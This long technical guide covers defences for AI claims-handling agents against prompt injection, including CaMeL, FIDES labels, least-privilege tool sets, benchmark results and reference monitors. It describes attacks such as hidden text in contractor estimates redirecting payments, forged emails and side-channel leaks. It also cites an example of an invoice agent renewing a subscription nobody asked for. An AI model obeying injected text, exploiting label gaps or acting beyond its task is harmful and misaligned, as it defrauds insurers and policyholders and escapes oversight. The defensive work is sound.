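These methods also address harm that controls on actions miss. If hidden text makes a summary agent report the wrong invoice amount, as in Gibney's test, a check on tool calls would not catch this because the agent has called no forbidden tool and sent nothing to a stranger. Designs that use separate models can keep the hostile text away from the choice of actions, but some model still has to read the document to summarize it.

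Insurers have an advantage over most websites because claimants and contractors usually give their names. If attempts are independent, a detector that flags only 20% of injections has an 89% chance of flagging at least one of ten attempts. The real chance may be much lower, because an attacker who finds a wording that avoids the detector can keep using it. Still, someone who needs several attempts risks a fraud investigation each time, provided that the insurer links flags from the same sender across emails and claims and has someone review them.

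## Designs that keep untrusted text away from the choice of actions

Training and filters make an agent less likely to obey an instruction in a contractor's estimate. Other defences, built into the software around the model, limit the harm when it obeys anyway. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle behind these defences, which is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

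Software can enforce this by settling which tools the agent will call before any model reads the estimate, or by tracking everything that came from the estimate and refusing sensitive tool calls that depend on it. CaMeL, a research system from 2025, does both. FIDES, from the same year, relies on tracking and lets its planning model choose each tool call during the task.

### Settling the actions first

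Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns. In the simplest, the action selector, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A policyholder's message might lead it to pick "send the claim status", and ordinary code then looks up the status and sends it. Because the model never reads the claim file, text in the file can't influence it, but the model also can't answer questions about the file.

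Plan-then-execute gives the agent more freedom. The model writes a list of tool calls from the insurer's instructions before it reads any outside content, and the software allows only those calls. If the plan for the burst-pipe claim is to read the estimate and email the policyholder a summary, hidden text in the estimate can't add a change of payee. The text can still alter what the email says, because the plan fixes which tools the agent uses but not the values it gives them. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant is replying to an attacker's email, and hidden text in that email makes the assistant search for private information and conceal it in the reply.

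In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number. The software then combines the answers. If a claim has 12 invoices, hostile text in one can falsify that invoice's amount but can't affect how the models read the other 11.

Context minimization defends against prompt injection by the caller. The software turns the caller's request into a database query, deletes the caller's words from the context, and then has the model write an answer from the result. This prevents the caller from dictating what the model does with the result, though the caller can still ask for someone else's record.

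### One model plans and another reads

The other two patterns build on the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can request tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, carries values between them.

For the burst-pipe claim, the pattern could work like this:

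1. The privileged model receives the insurer's task, which is to settle the claim, and asks for the estimate.
2. The orchestrator fetches the estimate and stores it in a variable. It tells the privileged model only the variable's name, ESTIMATE.
3. The privileged model asks for the repair cost in ESTIMATE. The quarantined model reads the document and answers, and the orchestrator stores the answer as AMOUNT.
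4. The privileged model requests a payment of AMOUNT to the policyholder. The orchestrator replaces the name with 18,400 as it calls the payment tool.

An instruction in the estimate reaches only the quarantined model, which can't act on it. The attacker may still be able to control what that model returns, though. If the model drafts a letter, for example, the attacker may be able to write part of it.

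The privileged model also works without the document's contents. It can pass AMOUNT to a tool, but it can't check whether the repair cost is high for a burst pipe or whether the estimate describes a slow leak. Those checks require giving it some information from the document.

### The estimate as four typed fields

One solution is to let the privileged model see the quarantined model's answers only if they fit a narrow format. The software can enforce the format through constrained decoding, which restricts the quarantined model at each step to tokens that fit. In the example, the quarantined model could return four fields.

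| Field | What the software accepts | What hostile text could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Date of loss | A calendar date | A false date that falls within the policy period |
| Cause | Burst pipe, slow leak, storm or other | A covered cause in place of an excluded one |
| Amount | A number up to 25,000 | $25,000 in place of $18,400 |
| Contractor | An ID from the insurer's register | The ID of another registered contractor |

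White text may tell the agent to approve the claim and change the payee, but the format has no field for approval or for a bank account, and the reader can't add one. The contractor field needs the most care because, if it accepted any text, it could carry a whole sentence to the privileged model. Ordinary code should therefore match the name to a register and refer unknown names to a person.

The format restricts what form an answer can take, but the answer can still be wrong. Hidden text could still make the reader return a wrong amount, such as $25,000, so the insurer needs the same price check that catches inflated invoices.

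Each document also needs its own reader. If one model read the estimate together with the report from the insurer's engineer, text in the estimate could change what the model reported of the engineer's findings.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends the dual-model pattern by having the privileged model write a program that calls the tools in order. The model writes it from the user's request and the list of tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, which calls a quarantined model to get information from documents.

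Unlike a simple list of steps, a program can include conditions. For example, it could have the agent pay the claim if the cause is a burst pipe and otherwise refer it to a handler. The estimate can influence which branch runs, but both branches existed before any model read the estimate.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, the interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the tag when the program passes the value to a tool. A bank account number from the estimate would therefore still be tagged as coming from the contractor several steps later. If the program fails, the privileged model uses the error message to write a new one. That message can contain text from a document, so CaMeL censors it before passing it to the model. Garby and colleagues point out that this censoring comes with no formal guarantee.

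### FIDES and its labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft introduced FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Information-flow control is an established computer security method that labels data, carries the labels along as programs use the data, and checks them before any sensitive action.

Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a simple choice between public and secret, or a list of the people allowed to read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

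- The result is trusted only if both pieces are trusted.
- Only people on both lists may read the result. If the lists are *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, the new list is *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>.

For example, claims staff and the policyholder may read the policy, but only claims staff may read the note on how much money the insurer has set aside for the claim. Only claims staff may therefore read a letter that uses information from both.

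Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context a model used to produce an answer, so FIDES gives each answer the combined label of everything in the context. Before running a tool, it checks the labels against two basic rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires the tool call and all its inputs to be trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

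These rules would stop most claims work if applied to an ordinary agent. Once the agent had read an estimate, its whole context would be untrusted, and the software would block every later payment, including the correct one. FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. If a field in a tool response would make the context's label stricter, the software stores that field in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. Trusted fields in the same response stay visible. The planner could therefore read the policy limit in a claim record while the policyholder's loss description stayed hidden.

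The planner can send a hidden variable to a quarantined model and specify the type of answer, and FIDES adds that type to the label. A yes or no carries less information than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. An insurer could therefore allow a payment that depends on an untrusted choice among four causes but refuse one that depends on untrusted free text.

### Where the change of payee fails

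With FIDES-style labels, the burst-pipe claim would go as follows.

| Proposed step | Relevant labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the policy | Trusted | Allowed |
| Read the estimate | Untrusted text, which goes into a variable | Allowed, but the planner sees only the variable's name |
| Look at the cause | Untrusted, but one of four choices | Allowed |
| Pay the policyholder's account on file | Trusted account, untrusted amount | Allowed only if the insurer makes an exception for the amount |
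| Change the payee to the account in the estimate | Untrusted account number | Refused |
| Email the policy to the contractor | The contractor is not a permitted reader | Refused |

The software refuses the payee change because the account number came from the contractor, whether or not anyone notices an attack. It would refuse even if the planner proposed the change only because the insurer sometimes pays contractors directly and the estimate gives bank details. If the policyholder logged in and entered the number, the insurer could label it trusted and the software would allow the change.

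The payment needs an exception because repair costs nearly always come from outsiders. Under the strict rule, the insurer could never pay a claim based on an estimate. It could instead accept an untrusted amount below a limit if the account is trusted. Someone has to decide when to accept untrusted values for each input of each tool.

Costa and colleagues say that the policies in their tests do not check tool arguments, the values that the agent passes to a tool. Under such a policy, a trusted planner could choose to change the payee and take the new account number from an untrusted variable. An insurer that copied the test policies could let the contractor's account number through, even though FIDES can enforce the stricter rule.

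### Results on AgentDojo

Most published figures for these designs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 629 security tests that each combine a task with an injection. Researchers measure the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of injections that achieve the attacker's goal.

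Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. At that rate, a claim that normally needs 100,000 input tokens would need 282,000.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. Without label checks, an ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections and FIDES allowed 21. With the checks on, neither allowed any. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding text in variables mainly let the agent still do more of its work. These are the shares of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

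| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent compares the last two columns, where both agents have the checks. FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an agent with no protection, partly because GPT-4o had trouble with variables and sometimes confused their names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points. Newer models may do better still. The CaMeL and FIDES averages come from different models, so they can't show which design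 is better.

The perfect security result is also partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is a reasonable way to test whether the checks work, but it means the labels were correct for every attack in the test. An insurer can't label fields this way because it doesn't know which ones future attacks will use.

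The bank tasks are the most relevant to claims work, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL scored far below its overall figure on them. They ran it on the 16 bank tasks three times each with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the runs with its policy checks off, but 37.5% with both models when the checks were on. The sample is small, and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with an agent of their own. But FIDES with its checks on also completed little more than half as many bank tasks as an ordinary agent without checks, so the difficulty doesn't seem specific to CaMeL.

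Garby and colleagues' own agent completed between 65% and 75% of the same runs with its checks always on. The agent can mark untrusted data as trusted, but the model has to write each of these endorsements into the program before it sees any outside content. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. Some of the tasks it could no longer complete involved reading a file and acting on its contents, which is similar to paying a claim based on an estimate.

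### Microsoft's release

Microsoft made a version of FIDES available to developers on 20 May 2026 by adding it to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) calls it experimental. A developer labels the data that each tool returns and states which labels each sensitive tool will accept. The framework combines the labels and checks them before a tool runs. By default, it also hides untrusted results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined one.

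If a call breaks a rule, the framework can block it or ask a person to approve it. For a change of payee, the approval request would show the tool and the label that caused the block. That is more useful than a bare request to confirm, but the handler still couldn't tell from it whether the policyholder agreed to the change.

Labels in the release are optional, and the framework treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If an insurer's developer forgets to label a tool that reads claim notes, a claimant's words in those notes could lead to a payment, and the notes could be emailed to anyone. The agent would still appear to work normally. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. An insurer can avoid this problem now by refusing to deploy any tool that lacks a label.

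The release also uses three levels of confidentiality (public, private and user identity) instead of the lists of readers that the research paper allows. With levels alone, an insurer can't specify that a letter may go to one policyholder but not another, so it would need a separate check on the recipient.

### Harder tasks

AgentDojo's tasks mostly suit designs that plan first. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill from a named file can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it starts. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. The tasks involve shopping, software projects and everyday errands, and take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer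 must log in first.

CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. Without a defence, the same models completed between 10% and 60% of the tasks, and attackers succeeded against GPT-4o 37.8% of the time. DRIFT, a defence that also starts from a plan but can revise it along the way, completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o and let through 0.8% of the attacks.

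CaMeL's score of zero doesn't predict how it would do on routine claims, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that no fixed plan can handle. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but CaMeL normally asks before taking actions that depend on untrusted content. They didn't test FIDES.

How much of this applies to an insurer depends on how many of its tasks are open-ended, and researchers disagree about how many are even within the same benchmark. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a plan that changes. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes any task where the right tool calls or the final answer depend on what the agent reads. By their count, seven of the 16 bank tasks alone (43.8%) qualify. An insurer could do its own count by checking how often, in a month of closed claims, staff could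 have listed the steps before opening the documents.

The wording of a task also affects how easily an agent can be attacked. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that rewrote its injections after learning only how often each one had worked. They sorted the tasks by how much the user left to the document. "Pay the policyholder $18,400" leaves nothing to it, "pay the amount on the estimate" leaves one value, and "deal with this letter" leaves the choice of action. Attacks succeeded much more often on tasks of the last kind. An insurer can therefore reduce its exposure by giving agents narrower tasks, whatever defence it uses.

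Some defences that restrict an agent's actions still protected against this attacker. That is encouraging, because Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for such systems comes from fixed attacks, which also made filters and training look much stronger than they were. They think a fixed check is probably harder to beat than a detector, since an attacker can't use persuasive text to make ordinary code change a label. An attacker who knows the design would look for wrong labels or rules that allow too much.

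### Wrong labels at the source

A label check works only if the first label is correct. One response from the claims database can mix the insurer's data with text written by outsiders, so labeling the whole response as trusted would let a policyholder's loss description pass every later check. Marking all handlers' notes as untrusted is safe but hides useful information from the planner.

Narisetty and colleagues argue that the designs they surveyed give too little detail on how to assign these first labels. Most of the designs label whatever the user types as trusted. FIDES does so by default but allows other labels, so an insurer could mark a caller's words as untrusted until the caller passes an identity check. A caller who passes the check may still be reading out an account number from a forged email.

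Labels help with the forged senders that Choi and colleagues tested. If the email tool marks the whole body of a message as untrusted, a fake second email inside that body is untrusted too, whatever name it carries. The protection can still fail if the planner then uses the quarantined model to check whether the policyholder agreed to direct payment, because the forgery may lead it to answer yes. Costa and colleagues correctly reason that a yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, but here the attacker needs only the false yes. For a change of payee, the insurer should refuse even a one-word answer drawn from an untrusted document.

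### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through how a system behaves rather than what it sends. Suppose an agent's program fetches the contractor's website only if the policy limit is above $25,000. The program never sends the limit, but the contractor can see the visit in the site's records and learn that the limit is above $25,000.

The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in CaMeL itself, according to Narisetty and colleagues. One resembles the website example, in that something visible depends indirectly on private data. In the other, the attacker causes an error, and the way the program fails reveals information. The paper also discusses a third, based on timing, which CaMeL's implementation reduces. FIDES has a similar gap by design. It controls the data that goes into a tool call, but an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something.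 Costa and colleagues accept this because closing the gap would mean blocking almost every outward action after the agent had read anything private.

Garby and colleagues found further leaks by examining CaMeL's code. CaMeL marks a public value as secret if a program changes it because of a secret, but not if the program leaves it unchanged because of that secret, even though the unchanged value reveals just as much. They also found that each failed run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about private data. Because CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part that tracks labels, an attacker who can cause repeated retries could collect these facts one at a time, and ten are enough to identify one value among 1,024.

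For most insurers, these leaks are probably less urgent than wrong labels. An outsider doesn't write the agent's program, so an attack depends on finding one that happens to leak something worth having. Another of the faults affects ordinary correspondence. When a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, as it does when filling in a letter template, the result can count as trusted.

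### When the document decides what happens next

Some work can't be planned until an agent or a person has read the document. For example, the letter from the neighbour's lawyer might require the insurer to put a deadline in the diary, send a reply or transfer the matter to the legal team.

FIDES offers a partial solution, in which the quarantined model chooses from a list of tasks that the insurer has written in advance. For incoming post, the tasks might be to record a deadline, open an address-change request, attach the letter to a claim or pass it to a handler. Whoever writes the letter can influence the choice but can't add to the list, so each option has to be safe even if an outsider picks it. Changing an address immediately would be unsafe, but opening an address-change request is safe if the insurer then contacts the policyholder through details already on file.

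The approach can fail when the document is supposed to say whom to pay. In Garby and colleagues' tests, only two of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed the user's instruction and made the attacker's payment. The CaMeL paper discusses the same case and places it outside its threat model. Labels can block this attack only by stopping the agent from making payments based on any such file, which also stops it from doing the task.

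Very broad tasks can undo the separation between planning and reading. In two runs with CaMeL's policy checks off, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that looked for each possible instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever had written the file could choose the agent's actions. An insurer that tells its agent to follow the instructions in a broker's email could get the same result.

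These designs also do not prevent attacks that change only what the model writes. The CaMeL paper does not aim to prevent misleading summaries, so a quarantined reader that misreports an engineer's doubts can still lead a handler to approve the wrong claim.

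## Giving the agent as few tools as possible

The agent in the water-damage example can search the records of all 200,000 customers, but it doesn't need this search to settle the burst-pipe claim. An instruction hidden in the estimate could lead it to run the search. If the insurer removes the search tool, the attack fails even when the model tries to follow the instruction.

Security engineers call this principle least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. In their airline example, a reservations clerk can book or cancel a seat for any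 passenger the clerk can name, but can't print the passenger list. The police have to request the list through a manager.

Most AI agents have much wider access than that clerk. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically call all its tools at any time, whether or not the task needs them.

### Why the model shouldn't choose

An agent that keeps all eight tools can't be relied on to use the narrowest one that works, even if the insurer instructs it to and nobody is attacking it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that in a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

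*FORTIS* (2026) describes what leads models to choose broader tools than they need. Models prefer tools with fewer required inputs, even when they already have the values the other tools require. They also tend to answer a request about several items with a tool that covers everything, and to switch to a more powerful tool when the narrow one lacks an optional feature. A claims agent asked about a couple's home and car policies might therefore search the whole customer database instead of opening the two policies.

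*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training models to tolerate temporary failures and use a more powerful tool only as a last resort. Even if this works well, injected text can still try to persuade the model that nothing else will work. Text can't make the software run a tool it doesn't have, but the software has to refuse the call. If it only leaves the tool out of the list it shows the model, an attacker who knows the tool's name may still get the agent to call it.

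### Removing, narrowing and splitting

Removing a tool is the simplest change, but the insurer has to know which tools the work requires, and a new agent has no usage history. *PRISM* (2026) suggests withholding tools and observing whether the agent can still complete its tasks. An insurer could do this with closed claims in a test system, though it would miss some tools that are rarely needed. If one claim in 500 requires a certain tool, a trial of 100 claims has an 82% chance of including none of them. Removing such a tool by mistake does fairly little harm, because the agent can pass the occasional claim that needs it to a handler.

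Narrowing a tool means limiting what it can do without removing it. A tool that can read any policy takes a policy number from the model, so hostile text can make the model supply someone else's. The software can prevent this by fixing the claim before the model starts work and letting the tool read only that claim's policy, with no number from the model. It can also leave data the agent doesn't need out of the claim record, such as the policyholder's bank details when the agent is assessing a burst pipe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the data a tool returns as a separate level of least privilege, alongside the choice of tools, the values passed to them and the authority that one agent hands to another.

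An agent that acts with a handler's own permissions, as agents on Guidewire's platform do, may still need narrower access, because the handler might be able to open thousands of claims while the agent's task concerns one. Access is harder to narrow for an agent that clicks through an old claims system as a person would. It has in effect a single tool, which can do anything its login allows, so the insurer has to restrict the login account.

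A developer can split the work between agents with different tools. GitLab, which makes software for programming teams, gives an example in its security guidance, *Security threats in agentic systems*. One agent reads a proposed change to a program and writes a review. Another agent, which never sees the change, posts the review as a comment. GitLab admits that an injection may still degrade or ruin the review.

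The split may also protect less than GitLab suggests. In its sample code, the reading agent can open other project files, and the writing agent posts whatever review it receives. An injection might lead the reading agent to copy a secret from a file into the review, which the writing agent would then publish. An insurer that splits a claims agent this way should restrict what passes between the parts, for example to the four typed fields that a quarantined model might extract from an estimate.

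### Deny by default and typed inputs

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a system refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If an insurer forgets to grant its agent a tool, the agent can't finish a task and somebody notices quickly. If the insurer instead allows every tool except those on a forbidden list and forgets to list one, ordinary work continues and nobody notices until an attacker uses that tool.

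Guidewire's platform follows this rule by denying tools by default. A developer has to authorise each tool and can't register a catch-all handler that would accept any call. The schema for a tool's inputs should use the narrowest type that works. For "set claim status", that would be a choice among open, approved, denied and closed. Inputs get no useful check if the schema accepts any text or if the tool has no schema.

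A schema, like the typed fields for an estimate, allows values that are valid but wrong, such as a neighbour's policy number. That is a good reason to avoid having the model supply such inputs where possible, and to have other software check the rest at each call.

The insurer also has to decide how the software picks the claim. If it uses the claim number in an email's subject line, anyone who sends an email can choose whose file the agent opens. Taking the claim number from a handler's work queue is safer.

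### Dangerous combinations

Reviewing tools one at a time can miss the main danger, which comes from combining them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent what to collect and where to send it. If the agent lacks any one of the three properties, the theft fails.

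One tool can provide two of these properties. "Read a claim" provides private data and untrusted content, and "fetch a web page" provides untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with only these two tools has the whole trifecta, even though both sound like harmless reading tools. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public reports written by strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes.

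He adds that vendors usually fix such flaws by closing the outbound channel, but can't do this for customers who combine tools from different suppliers. Those customers have to check the combinations themselves. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, recommends testing tools together as well as separately. This is much easier with a short list, since three tools form only three pairs while eight form 28.

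The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. A contractor who gets the payee changed can take $18,400 without seeing any private records.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

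- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a claim record. A new session begins when the software gives the model a fresh context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session has to work under supervision, with a person's approval or another reliable check.

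A claims agent has to read outsiders' documents and can't assess most claims without private data, so under the rule it may not act alone. Meta does allow an agent to change properties partway through a session. For example, the claims agent could look up the contractor's website before it has access to any customer data, then permanently lose web access before opening the claim. Text from the website would still be in the context, but the agent would have no way to send the claim anywhere.

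### Whether two properties are safe

Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it could act only on non-sensitive systems, such as an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

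Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection if the insurer classifies its systems correctly. The payment system is obviously important, but an insurer might overlook a shared diary, where an injected instruction could delete the deadline for answering the neighbour's lawyer.

A claims agent limited to untrusted text and private data could still cause harm, because hidden text could falsify a summary. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's response, which it counts among the less serious results of prompt injection. That may be right for a personal email assistant, but a claims handler may rely on the summary to decide whether to pay $18,400.

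### From eight tools to three

OpenAI's guide provides terms for comparing sets of tools. An agent's reach is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its blast radius is the harm still possible after the enforced controls take effect. The guide also recommends identifying the most serious effect the agent can complete before another person or system must make an independent decision.

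Requiring a handler to approve every email can shrink the example agent's blast radius without changing its reach. The agent can still read 200,000 customers' records, and OpenAI warns that those records might leave by another permitted path. Telling the model not to search customer records changes neither the blast radius nor the reach, because nothing enforces the instruction.

Suppose the insurer cuts the eight tools to three: read this claim, read this claim's policy, and propose a status. The two reading tools take no inputs. The third tool accepts one of the four statuses and a short explanation, and puts both in a handler's queue. The insurer also moves the claims phone line to staff or a separate agent, because anything the agent says to a caller goes outside the company.

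| | Eight tools | Three tools |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whose records the agent can read | 200,000 | One, plus other people named in the claim file |
| Largest payment it can make alone | $25,000 | None |
| Number of payments it can make alone | No limit | None |
| Most serious effect it can complete alone | Repeated payments to an attacker, or the release of customer records in bulk | A wrong proposal in a handler's queue |
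| Work passed to staff | Claims above $25,000 | Every final decision and payment, payee changes, contractor checks, emails and phone calls |

In the ordinary burst-pipe claim, the three-tool agent makes three calls instead of six and leaves a handler to check the contractor, approve the claim, pay it and email the policyholder. If the handler's work takes ten minutes per claim, 1,000 such claims a month will need about 167 hours of staff time. Ordinary code could reduce that by checking the contractor against a register and sending a standard email after the handler approves the claim.

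### The cost of narrow agents

An insurer that bought an agent to settle claims may reasonably complain if it can only add them to a queue. This loss of usefulness can also weaken security. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push people towards less governed alternatives. A handler who finds the approved agent useless might paste the claim file into a general assistant that can also search the web and send email. That would recreate the trifecta outside the insurer's own logs and limits.

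OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens, and because it sells agents, it has an interest in customers not restricting them too much. The risk is still plausible enough for an insurer to measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of least privilege should count wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

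Removing "search customers" and "change payee" would make no difference to the ordinary burst-pipe claim, but removing the payment tool affects every claim the agent used to settle. An insurer could therefore start by removing the tools that ordinary claims don't need, then decide whether to restore a narrow payment tool that can pay only the claim being handled, once, to the account on file and below a low limit.

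Some researchers hope to avoid fixing an agent's tools permanently by granting access for one step and withdrawing it afterwards. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, lists this as an open question and notes that it fits poorly with recurring tasks. Some systems also work out the necessary access from a written description of the task, and a manipulated description may lead them to grant too much. If that description includes a policyholder's email, an outsider can influence which tools the agent receives. Setting the tools by type of job avoids this.

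### Tools that grow

Even a short list of tools can become dangerous over time. OpenAI's guide points out that a connector that only reads data today may gain a write action or a new destination in an update. For example, a weather service that supplied storm records might start offering to email reports. If the insurer approved the whole connector, the agent can use the new action immediately, whereas approving actions individually keeps it unavailable until someone reviews it.

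An update can also add an input to a tool the insurer has already approved, such as a field for copying a message to a second recipient. Deny by default won't stop this, because the tool's name hasn't changed. A strict schema will stop it if the insurer's software checks inputs against its own saved copy, not the latest version from the supplier.

Staff requests can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose a handler asks for the agent to send routine acknowledgements. Adding "send email" to the three-tool agent gives it a way to send out everything it reads, so the insurer should review the new tool alongside the existing ones and limit where messages can go. OpenAI prefers grants that expire to permanent ones. When a grant expires, somebody has to check whether the agent still needs the tool.

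## Authorisation decided outside the model

Even a narrow payment tool needs a check that compares each request with the claim the agent is handling, the account on file and the amount the insurer has already paid, and refuses any request that doesn't match. If the model does the checking, a contractor can try to persuade it to approve a payment it should refuse. Authorisation outside the model leaves the decision to ordinary code, which looks up the facts itself and doesn't take the contractor's arguments as input.

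### The reference monitor

In computer security, such code is called a reference monitor, a term that goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt to use a protected resource against a policy. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise it, the monitor must run on every request, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify.

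An insurer would put the monitor between the agent and the core system, which holds the policies, claims and payments. For the monitor to run on every request, the agent must have no other way into the core system. A database password in a configuration file, or a login to the old claims screens, would let it bypass the monitor. The rules must resist tampering, so they can't sit in the model's instructions or in a file the agent can edit. The size requirement rules out a second language model as the judge. Engineers can read a few pages of code and work out what it will do with any request, but they can't do that with a model.

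OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system itself should enforce the payment limit. Guidewire tells developers to repeat the authorisation check before every tool call because permissions can change between calls, for example if a fraud investigator freezes a claim while the agent is working on it. The monitor should also refuse a request when it can't reach the data it needs. Guidewire's platform similarly blocks traffic when one of its guardrails is unavailable.

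### Checking one payment

If the agent requests an $18,400 payment on the burst-pipe claim, the code needs five facts before it can approve the request. It must get each fact from a source the model can't write to.

| Question | Where the code finds the answer | A request it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting? | The running agent's own credential | A payment requested by the agent that only summarises files |
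| For whom? | The login that started the task | A payment that this handler has no authority to make |
| On which record? | The claim number that the work queue attached to the task | A payment on the neighbour's claim |
| For what task? | The task type that the software stored at the start | A payment during a task to summarise the file |
| Within what limit? | The payment records, the policy limit and the account on file | A second $18,400, or any payment to the contractor's account |

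OpenAI's guide has a similar list and adds that another system should be able to verify the answers. An investigator could then trace a payment back to the person who started the task and the agent that carried it out.

The task is probably the easiest of the five to overlook. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be acceptable, but nobody asked the agent to sign contracts.

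None of these checks shows whether the amount in the estimate is fair.

### Whose authority the agent carries

On Guidewire's platform, each request carries the identity of the user who called the agent, in a field called GW-User-Context. Guidewire tells developers to base access decisions on this identity and not to build any tool or cache that returns more than the user may see. The insurer's tools shouldn't take the user's name from the model, because text in an estimate could then get the model to give a manager's name. Guidewire also notes that some retrieval paths use shared collections, which it protects with identifiers that are hard to guess and by separating one insurer's data from another's. An insurer needs to know which of its records are in these collections.

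An agent that works through the claims inbox overnight has no user to act as. If it ran under a handler's account, its actions would be logged as those of someone who wasn't working at the time. OpenAI recommends giving agents their own identities, separate from those of employees, and linking each task to whoever or whatever started it.

Its guide also describes short-lived credentials. Starting a task creates a token, which is data that proves a permission. The token is tied to the running agent and to the user or system that started the task. The agent's software exchanges it for narrower credentials, each meant for one resource and one action. For the burst-pipe claim, a credential might allow one payment on that claim in the next ten minutes. If hidden text leads the model to request a payment on another claim, the software has no credential for it. The credentials also stay out of the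 model's context, so nobody can persuade the model to reveal them.

If something goes wrong, the insurer has to stop the agent and, as a separate step, cancel its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave credentials that other systems still accept, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

### Verifying callers

A telephone caller has no login, so the insurer's software has to create the equivalent. It can open a session record for each call with the status "unverified". The model asks the caller for the policy number and a one-time code that the software sent to the phone number on file, then passes the answers to a verification function, which checks them, counts failures across calls, and sets the status. The function returns only "verified" or "not verified", so the model can't tell an impostor which detail was wrong.

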